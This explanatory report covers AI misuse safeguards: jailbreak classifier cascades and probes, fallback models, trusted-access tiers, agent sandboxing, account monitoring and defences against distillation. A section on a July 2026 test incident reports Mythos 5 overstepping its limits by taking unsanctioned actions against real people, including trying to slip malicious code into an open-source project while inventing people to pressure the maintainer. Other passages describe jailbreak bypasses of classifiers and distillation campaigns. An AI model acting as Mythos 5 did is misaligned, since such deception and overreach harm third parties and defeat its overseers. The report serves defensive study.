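In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed around 10% of traffic on to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request, the cascade used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of that, so reducing its compute was the obvious way to save more.

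OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage checks the topic, such as whether a conversation concerns biology, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. A topic filter would save the tutoring company much less than a jailbreak filter. If a fifth of pupils' questions are about biology, all of those would go to the costly second classifier, even though nearly all are homework.

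### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe makes the first stage almost free because the main model has already done most of the computation. The simplest kind gives each token the score

z = w · a + b,

where a is a list of numbers taken from the model's layers, and w and b are values the probe learned in training. A standard function converts z into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

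A probe that scores every token can raise a false alarm at any of the thousands of tokens in a long answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. For example, with a window of four, scores of −3, −3, 5 and −3 average −1, which gives a probability of 27%, while the 5 alone would have given 99%.

They also fixed a problem with harmful answers that open harmlessly. Each exchange in the training data has only one label, so an ordinary loss penalises the probe for giving a low score to the harmless first sentence of a harmful answer. They weighted each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's score at that position, so that the highest scores count most.

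Suppose the averaged scores at three points in a harmful answer are −4, −2 and 3. Without weights, the penalties are 4.02, 2.13 and 0.05, so nearly all of the loss comes from the harmless opening. Weights of 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992 reduce the total from 6.19 to 0.07. If the answer were harmless, the same weights would keep the penalty for the score of 3 large, because one confident false alarm is enough to stop the answer.

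On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe was almost as good as a classifier that needs much more compute, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which matters for a science tutor. The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so the researchers combined them. In the final system, the probe scores every conversation, and the classifier runs when the probe's score is high enough. The deciding score is then 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

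| System | Compute, compared with the older pair | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier and one-eighth of that of the first cascade. In December 2025, Anthropic ran it as a "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. If the older pair still added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve a model, the new system would add less than 1%.

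Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier study's 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, so the drop is smaller than it looks. The exchange classifier and the first cascade both refused fewer requests than the final system.

The gain in robustness is also uncertain. If the old and final systems were equally robust, chance would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer designs lowers that figure to just under 5%, but the questions and rewards changed partway through the testing.

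Testers also found fewer universal jailbreaks against the newer systems. They found four against the older pair after an average of 27 hours each, one against the exchange classifier after 100 hours, and none against the final system in 1,736 hours. But testers in the first cascade's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak either, and experts outside the programme later broke that system with substantial effort and automated tools.

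A probe would suit the school copies, too, because it would hardly slow down a laptop.

### Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The two models share weights, so the main difference between them at launch was their classifiers. Anyone can use Fable, but only approved organisations can use Mythos, which has some of the safeguards lifted.

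When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also lists help with building frontier AI models as a target. The user still got an answer, but without the extra ability that made Fable dangerous. Fable therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests.

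Anthropic reported that fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of requests that the earlier system refused, because a session can contain many requests. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of 50-request sessions would contain at least one fallback. In practice, the fallbacks must cluster among certain users. A biologist would have seen them constantly at launch, when the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions.

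In a launch test with fallback turned off, so that the classifiers simply blocked, Fable made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, though no one tried to evade the safeguards. In another launch test, an outside tester sent individual harmful cyber requests, plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them.

An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. This rules out only jailbreaks that are easy to find, because even if these testers found one every 330 hours on average, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them take enough time and resources that they can be detected before anyone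 uses them at scale.

### How Anthropic adjusted the boundary

Fable's cyber classifiers sort requests into four categories. The examples below come from the rules that Anthropic published in July 2026.

| Category | Example | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
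| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | Allow |

Anthropic calls the precautionary part a safety margin. The company blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

The margin came under scrutiny within days of the launch. Amazon researchers got past the safeguards and had Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor because weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique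 in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for deciding how urgently to respond to a cyber jailbreak. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easy it is to find. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the score is 0 regardless of the rest. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

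In biology, by contrast, Anthropic blocked nearly everything. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this let the company release Fable weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise classifier. Useful and dangerous biology research can look alike. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came out of work on toxic parts of snake venom.

In August 2026, after consulting experts, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The update mostly helps people who ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

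Anthropic has also moved the boundary as its models have improved. Fable 5.1 was better at cyber tasks, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin, but better classifiers meant it still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest rating on the scale. Claude Sonnet 5 is much weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks and has lighter safeguards, similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

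Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, keeps the same arrangement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Fable and Mythos still differ only in how permissive their safeguards are, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes them as one underlying model.

### Setting the threshold

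Anthropic set the thresholds in its classifier research by fixing the false-alarm rate first. It chose the score that would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through. The tutoring company could do the same by ranking 20,000 harmless questions from its own pupils by score and setting the threshold just below the 20th highest. With only 20 questions above the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.15%.

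A science tutor should measure the refusal rate on its own pupils' questions because the rate depends on who is asking. The same WildChat setting produced refusal rates of 0.073% and 0.038% on Anthropic's live traffic for two systems. Science homework probably resembles weapons questions more than ordinary chat does, so the tutor's rate could easily be higher than 0.1%. A shadow run of a few weeks would show which lessons trigger the classifier before any pupil sees a refusal.

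The best threshold also depends on what the company does with flagged questions. Suppose the website gets 100,000 questions a day, 10 of them harmful, and that a wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm and a harmful answer does 200. Instead of refusing flagged questions, the company can pass them to a less helpful mode, which we assume is as safe as a refusal. Sending a harmless pupil's question to this mode does only 0.1 units of harm.

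| Threshold | Harmless questions flagged | Harmful questions missed | Daily cost if it blocks | Daily cost if it falls back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 810 | 801 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2 | 500 | 410 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,200 | 300 |

The middle threshold is best if the company blocks flagged questions, but the lowest is best if it uses a fallback instead, even though the lowest threshold flags ten times as many harmless questions. This helps explain how Anthropic could give Fable such a wide safety margin and still keep it useful.

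### Whether to block, fall back or flag

Blocking suits requests that no model should fulfil, such as those for sexual content involving children. Passing them to a weaker model would not help, because the harm doesn't depend on the model's ability.

Fallback suits subjects where a basic answer is safe but an expert one might not be. The company has no weaker version of the tutor, but it could switch the tutor into a stricter mode for flagged questions or show a page that a chemistry teacher has approved. It would have to test the fallback as carefully as the tutor, because the fallback would receive all the most suspicious questions.

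The third option is to let the answer through and flag it for review. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, says Anthropic's system decides whether to allow, monitor or block each cyber request. Monitoring suits questions that are harmless alone but worrying in a series, such as a pupil's questions about one hazardous ingredient after another. It's a poor choice when one answer could do serious damage, because it can't undo an answer the pupil has already read.

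Reviewers' time also limits how many conversations a company can flag. If each case takes three minutes, 100 flags a day take five hours to review and 1,000 take fifty. The company must keep the conversations long enough for someone to read them, which is a serious matter when the users are children. Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

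Finally, the company has to decide whether to tell users when a classifier has limited or rerouted their request. A visible fallback lets honest users rephrase a question or go elsewhere, but it also helps attackers work out what the classifier catches. At launch, Anthropic limited Fable's help on some requests about building frontier AI models and did not tell the user. Many users objected, and within two days Anthropic replaced this with a visible fallback to an Opus model, a change it recorded in its system card on June 11. The case for telling pupils is even stronger with the tutor, because a child may mistake a deliberately limited answer for a complete one.

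## Controlling who may use the model and what it may reach

The tutoring company's account records contain information that no classifier can get from a single conversation, such as the pupil's identity and earlier questions. The company can use these records to limit how much each pupil asks, suspend an account, or give a teacher help that it would refuse a pupil. If the tutor can also use tools, the company has to decide what those tools may access.

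### A task split into harmless questions

Suppose a pupil wants to forge a doctor's note. On Monday the pupil asks the tutor what symptoms tonsillitis causes, on Tuesday how long it lasts, and on Wednesday which medicines doctors prescribe. All three are normal biology questions, and if a classifier checks one message at a time, nothing in any of them would justify blocking it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can split malicious tasks in this way, or spread the steps across several accounts.

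Looking at a whole account helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose 1 in 10,000 pupils is working towards something dangerous, and such a pupil is three times as likely as the others to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the probability that a pupil is doing so to only about 1 in 3,300. Eight multiply the odds by 3⁸, or 6,561, which raises the probability to about 40%.

That calculation treats each question as separate evidence, which it often isn't. A pupil with a project on mining might ask all eight questions about explosives for one innocent reason, so someone should read the conversations before the company suspends the account.

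A pupil with four accounts could also ask two of the questions from each, and no account would then look worse than about 1 in 1,100. Rate limits have the same weakness. If it takes 5,000 attempts to find a jailbreak, the tutor's limit of 50 requests a day makes the search take 100 days on one account but five days on twenty. Suspending an account also achieves little if the user can open a new one in a minute.

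These controls therefore work only if extra accounts are hard to get. The tutoring company can have schools create the accounts, one for each pupil on the register. A company that sells to the public has to ask for something harder to get in bulk than email addresses, such as identity documents. It can also watch for warning signs that the Frontier Model Forum lists, including logins from unexpected places and suspicious patterns of automated requests.

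### How long to keep the records

A company can review patterns across requests only if it keeps the requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's service. The rule will also cover future models of similar ability. Anthropic uses the records to look for new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to find harmless requests that its classifiers wrongly flag. It has promised not to train new models on the records or use them for anything unrelated to safety. It logs every time a person looks at the records, and almost always deletes them after the 30 days.

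The rule still reduces privacy for business customers. Their requests can contain medical records, legal advice or unreleased code, and they now have to trust Anthropic's staff and security with this material for a month. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that comprehensive logging raises significant privacy concerns. It suggests that access controls without detailed monitoring may suit people who handle sensitive or classified information.

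The tutoring company's records contain children's questions. At 100,000 questions a day, a 30-day log holds 3 million, and someone who broke into it could read them all. Keeping only flagged conversations would reduce that risk, but it would also delete the harmless-looking early steps needed to see a pattern.

Thirty days may also be too short, because an attacker who asks one question every five weeks never has more than one in the log. Incidents can also take months to discover. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, in test records that a 30-day rule would have erased long before.

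After that discovery, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude look more closely at the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

A company could delete the text and keep only a running risk score for each account. That would catch slower attacks, but no one could later check whether a high score was fair.

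### Trusted access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's cyber models

A request to demonstrate a software flaw might come from a criminal or from someone paid to fix it. Suppose answering a harmful request is 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The company should then refuse any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. If 1 in 100 of these requests is harmful when they come from the general public, but only 1 in 10,000 when they come from people the company has vetted, it should refuse the public and answer the vetted users. Trusted-access programmes apply this reasoning by lifting some safeguards for approved users.

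At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, to members of Project Glasswing. These cyberdefenders and critical infrastructure providers already had an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic planned to add partners in consultation with the US government and to open a programme to which cybersecurity organisations could apply. It also planned to give a few life scientists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. Biologists don't need help with hacking, so lifting one set of safeguards at a time limits the damage if Anthropic admits the wrong person.

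OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows responses to the same requests at different levels of access. When a user asked for code demonstrating a publicly known flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected software. For a vetted defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the code but wouldn't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, ran it on a test service.

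These levels differ in where the control sits. Vetted users of GPT-5.5 get fewer refusals from its classifiers, a change OpenAI can make at the interface. OpenAI still blocks these users from using the model for credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive, so part of the difference is in that model's weights.

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had reorganised its Daybreak programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table shows what each tier offers on four OpenAI models.

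| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI decides whom to admit based on the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the intended use, the risk, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee admission. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, and sign in with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal than a password.

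Approved users also have to turn Daybreak on for the requests that need it. They may use it only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't build it into products for their own customers, whom OpenAI hasn't vetted.

The strictest conditions apply to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November 2026. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited it to a small number of customers because of concern that attackers could use it to make cyberattacks much more powerful. Customers must register the internet addresses their requests come from, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to use the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also describes the model as trained to stay within the scope researchers set, which adds an embedded safeguard to the access checks.

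### What an agent's tools may reach

An agent is a model that acts through tools. It only writes requests to use them, and separate software carries out or rejects each one. Permissions set in that software therefore apply however the model words its requests, as long as the software works correctly.

If the tutoring company turned the tutor into an agent, it might set these permissions:

| Tool | Allowed without asking | Needs a teacher's approval | Never allowed |
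|---|---|---|---|
| School records | Reading the signed-in pupil's marks | Adding a comment to a report | Reading other pupils' marks |
| Email | Drafting a message | Sending it to a parent | Sending it to anyone outside the school's contacts |
| Code runner | Running a pupil's program for ten seconds | Running it for longer | Connecting to the internet |
| Web browser | Reading pages on 40 approved sites | Reading another site | Posting, uploading or creating accounts |

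Approval only helps if the teacher reads what the agent proposes. A teacher who gets 200 approval requests a day will soon accept them without reading them, so the company should require approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

The code runner belongs in a sandbox, which *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. In the tutor's case, the software could start a temporary virtual computer, copy in only the pupil's program, run it, return the result and delete the computer. A program that erased every file it could find would erase only files on that temporary computer.

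A sandbox with an open internet connection can protect the company's own computers and still leave other people's exposed. The company therefore needs network limits too, and those limits should distinguish reading from writing. An agent that only needs to download software shouldn't be able to post messages on the site it downloads from.

### The July 2026 incident at AISI

AISI tested the hacking ability of seven models by running one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. Each model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs.

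Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the actions from succeeding.

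Fable 5 shares Mythos 5's weights, but it made no progress on offensive cyber tasks in a launch test with its classifiers on. The two tests used different tasks, so we can't tell from them how much the missing classifiers or the internet connection contributed. Still, without a route to the internet, an agent could have written the same malicious code but could not have sent it to the maintainer.

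The sandbox worked, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems. The weaknesses were the open connection and monitoring that AISI hadn't designed for the test. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI's instructions were partly to blame. They didn't forbid agents from deceiving people or using the internet against them, and in some runs a mistake made the challenge appear impossible by legitimate means. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the challenge in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar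 results.

A better prompt would therefore have been a weak fix. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Trusted access wouldn't have helped either, since AISI was a trusted tester with permission to turn the classifiers off, and vetting users doesn't limit what an agent might do on its own.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and redesigning the tests. OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

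Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some security experts think sealing models off from the network during tests may hide what they can do. Testers could restore some realism with a closed copy of the websites an agent needs, though someone would have to build it and keep it up to date. OpenAI plans live monitoring of its unreleased models that would alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. That would have been much faster than AISI's three days, but an agent can send a message in seconds, possibly before the alert arrives.

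The cyber safeguards were also off in the four earlier Anthropic incidents, but those had a different cause. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. A tester should therefore try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before starting, and not rely on the settings page.

### Taking access away

A deployer that keeps the weights on its servers can grant or withdraw access for one user, one business or everyone. OpenAI removes individuals from Daybreak if they turn off the required account security, and they must verify their identity again to get back in. When an organisation changes a project's access to Daybreak, the change takes effect within 15 minutes.

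US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026, and it restored them in July. Anthropic could cut off access because customers used the models through servers and never held the weights. If it had published the weights, every downloaded copy would have kept working even after Anthropic shut down its own service.

The suspension also cut off people who had done nothing wrong, including defenders who were using Mythos 5 to protect critical software. A business that depends on a single served model should have another one ready. Revoking access does not take back what users already have, such as working attack code or answers collected to train a rival model.

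### Who gets left out

Checks on who may use a model will turn away some people who would have used it well. Independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. After a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI removed some Blue users and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

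OpenAI responds that most defensive work doesn't need the most permissive models, and that it expects to widen access as verification improves. This is reasonable for a security team at a large company but less convincing for a lone researcher, who gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but still faces the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Allowing appeals to someone outside OpenAI would address more of the complaint.

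Trusted access also gives a few companies, and the governments they consult, a say in who can defend themselves with the best tools. A small hospital may need those tools as badly as a bank does, but the bank can more easily show that it will strengthen cybersecurity for others. The usual defence is that access can start small and widen in stages as the developer learns how people use the model, which works only if access does keep widening. A developer could make this easier to judge by publishing how many applicants it rejects, from which countries and for what reasons.

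The opposite complaint is that the checks are too easy to fool. An identity document proves who someone is but not what they intend, and someone else can take over an honest user's account. In the example above, the company could answer vetted users because only 1 in 10,000 of their requests was harmful. If attackers controlled 1 in 500 of the approved accounts and used them as often as other users used theirs, about 1 in 500 requests would be harmful, and the company should go back to refusing. These risks are why OpenAI insists on security keys and the Frontier Model Forum suggests monitoring users with extra access more closely.

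In a school, the most likely impostor is a pupil using a teacher's unlocked laptop. The tutoring company could ask teachers to sign in again before turning on full solutions, and it could turn the setting off when the lesson ends.

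## Keeping outsiders from distilling a served model

Closing an account doesn't take back the answers a provider has already sent. Someone who has collected enough of them can use them to train another model, and that student model may gain much of the original model's ability. The student won't have the classifiers, identity checks or monitoring around the original, because those run on the provider's servers and aren't part of the answers.

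Distillation is routine, and the tutoring company depends on it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) calls distillation authorised when a company distils its own models or has a permissive licence. Adversarial distillation is often covert and often breaks the provider's terms. The brief lists five methods, three of which target the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

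| Method | What the distiller collects | Honest user who might ask the same |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought exfiltration | Reasoning and answers for hard questions | A pupil who wants to see the working |
| Chain-of-thought critiquing | Corrections to reasoning the distiller supplies | A student checking a proof |
| Chain-of-thought autograding | Scores with the reasons behind them | A teacher marking essays |
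| Prompt generation for reinforcement learning | Answers the student must learn to match so well that another model can't tell them apart | A firm comparing two models |
| Synthetic data generation | Large sets of questions and answers | A developer making test data |

Distillers mostly want skill in mathematics and science, coding and tool use, images and diagrams, or general reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every method also has benign uses, so the provider can infer very little from a single request.

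### The 2026 disclosures

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. OpenAI and Google made similar disclosures that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, Lawfare reports.

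By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven companies and gave much larger counts.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
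| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count given |

These counts measure traffic, and not every exchange necessarily became a training example. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot silently passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

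The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory the same month, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with other evidence. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, nor Anthropic Sonnet 4.5 until September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or got the dates wrong. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, while Anthropic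 says the campaigns it traced targeted its Opus models. Both could be true if Moonshot bought Fable's answers from a reseller.

### How much distillation narrowed the gap

Distillation isn't illegal in itself. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

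An American official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. American companies also have an interest in this argument. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes them look less effective than they are.

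Experiments on small models suggest that distillation gives a developer a useful start but leaves a lot of work to do. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics by distillation, reinforcement learning, or both in sequence. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and the combination beat both. A company that copies answers therefore still needs computing power and engineers to make full use of them. These experiments can't show how much of any particular Chinese model's ability came from Claude or GPT.

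### Contract terms and coordinated accounts

OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. The tutoring company should check the terms for its teacher model before it collects any answers. Terms work well on a company like this one, which is easy to identify and locate and has reason to keep a good relationship with its supplier. When the distiller is abroad and uses false identities, the terms mostly give the provider grounds to close accounts.

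To find those accounts, Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive prompts focused on a few abilities, and for signs that accounts are linked, such as shared payment methods. NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more use than expected for their price.

Limiting each account's requests wouldn't be enough to prevent distillation. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. A software developer's coding agent could plausibly make that many on a busy day. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against all of them together. But when it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

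Small campaigns would be even harder to notice. For a 2024 paper that Reuters reviewed, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's models. Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

Detection also needs to be fast. Javaheri and colleagues think that existing methods for detecting distillation across many requests mostly identify it after the fact. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But MiniMax had already made millions of requests, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's launch.

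### Hiding the reasoning

A student model learns more from a written-out solution than from the answer alone, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show users only a summary of their models' reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new developer accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before the model's encrypted reasoning in a conversation. This could inconvenience honest developers who edit long conversations, for example to shorten them.

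Summaries of a model's reasoning give less protection against distillation than they seem to. Javaheri and colleagues ran a test with a teacher whose full reasoning they could see. A student trained from summaries and answers did worse than one trained on the full reasoning, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no difference. They got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Students trained from Gemini Flash 3.6's summaries also improved, but the team had no full reasoning from Gemini to compare them with.

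All of these students had at most 3 billion parameters, and the tests covered only mathematics. The researchers expect the same to hold for larger models and for agents, but they haven't shown it. They still see some value in summaries, which add work for the distiller and help hide sensitive information, such as memorised passwords.

A provider could hide more, but the tutoring company can't hide its tutor's working, because the working is what pupils come for.

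### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving the reasoning visible but making it bad training material. The sampling software favours tokens that are plausible under the teacher model but would make a student trained on them worse at a chosen task. The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will use, so it tests the effect on a proxy student.

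Let ℓ(θ) be the error on the protected task of a model with weights θ, and let θ_P be the proxy's weights. One small training step on a candidate token v would change the proxy's error by

Δ(v) = ℓ(θ_P + η∇ln p(v; θ_P)) − ℓ(θ_P),

where p(v; θ_P) is the proxy's probability for v, ∇ln p(v; θ_P) is the direction that makes v more likely, and η is the size of the step. If Δ(v) is positive, learning to write v makes the proxy worse. The software then draws each token with a probability proportional to

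exp( ln q(v) / τ + λΔ(v) ),

where q(v) is the teacher's probability and τ is the temperature. The provider uses λ to decide how much harm to the student should count. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary sampling.

Suppose the teacher is partway through a subtraction problem and τ is 1:

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Δ | With λ = 0.5 | With λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtract | 0.60 | −1 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
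| deduct | 0.39 | +1 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| fibre | 0.01 | +3 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

At the lower setting, the teacher mostly swaps one sensible word for another, but at the higher setting it writes nonsense more than half the time.

Working out Δ directly would take a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They make a second copy of the proxy, moved a small distance ε in the direction g = ∇ℓ(θ_P), which makes it worse at the task. Apart from a constant that λ can absorb,

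Δ(v) ≈ [ln p(v; θ_P + εg) − ln p(v; θ_P)] / ε.

If the worsened copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, that token is bad training material. The provider has to run both copies of the proxy for every token the teacher generates. In the main experiment, the teacher had 7 billion parameters and the proxy 3 billion, so running both copies nearly doubled the computing. The extra computing would be relatively small for a much larger teacher with the same proxy.

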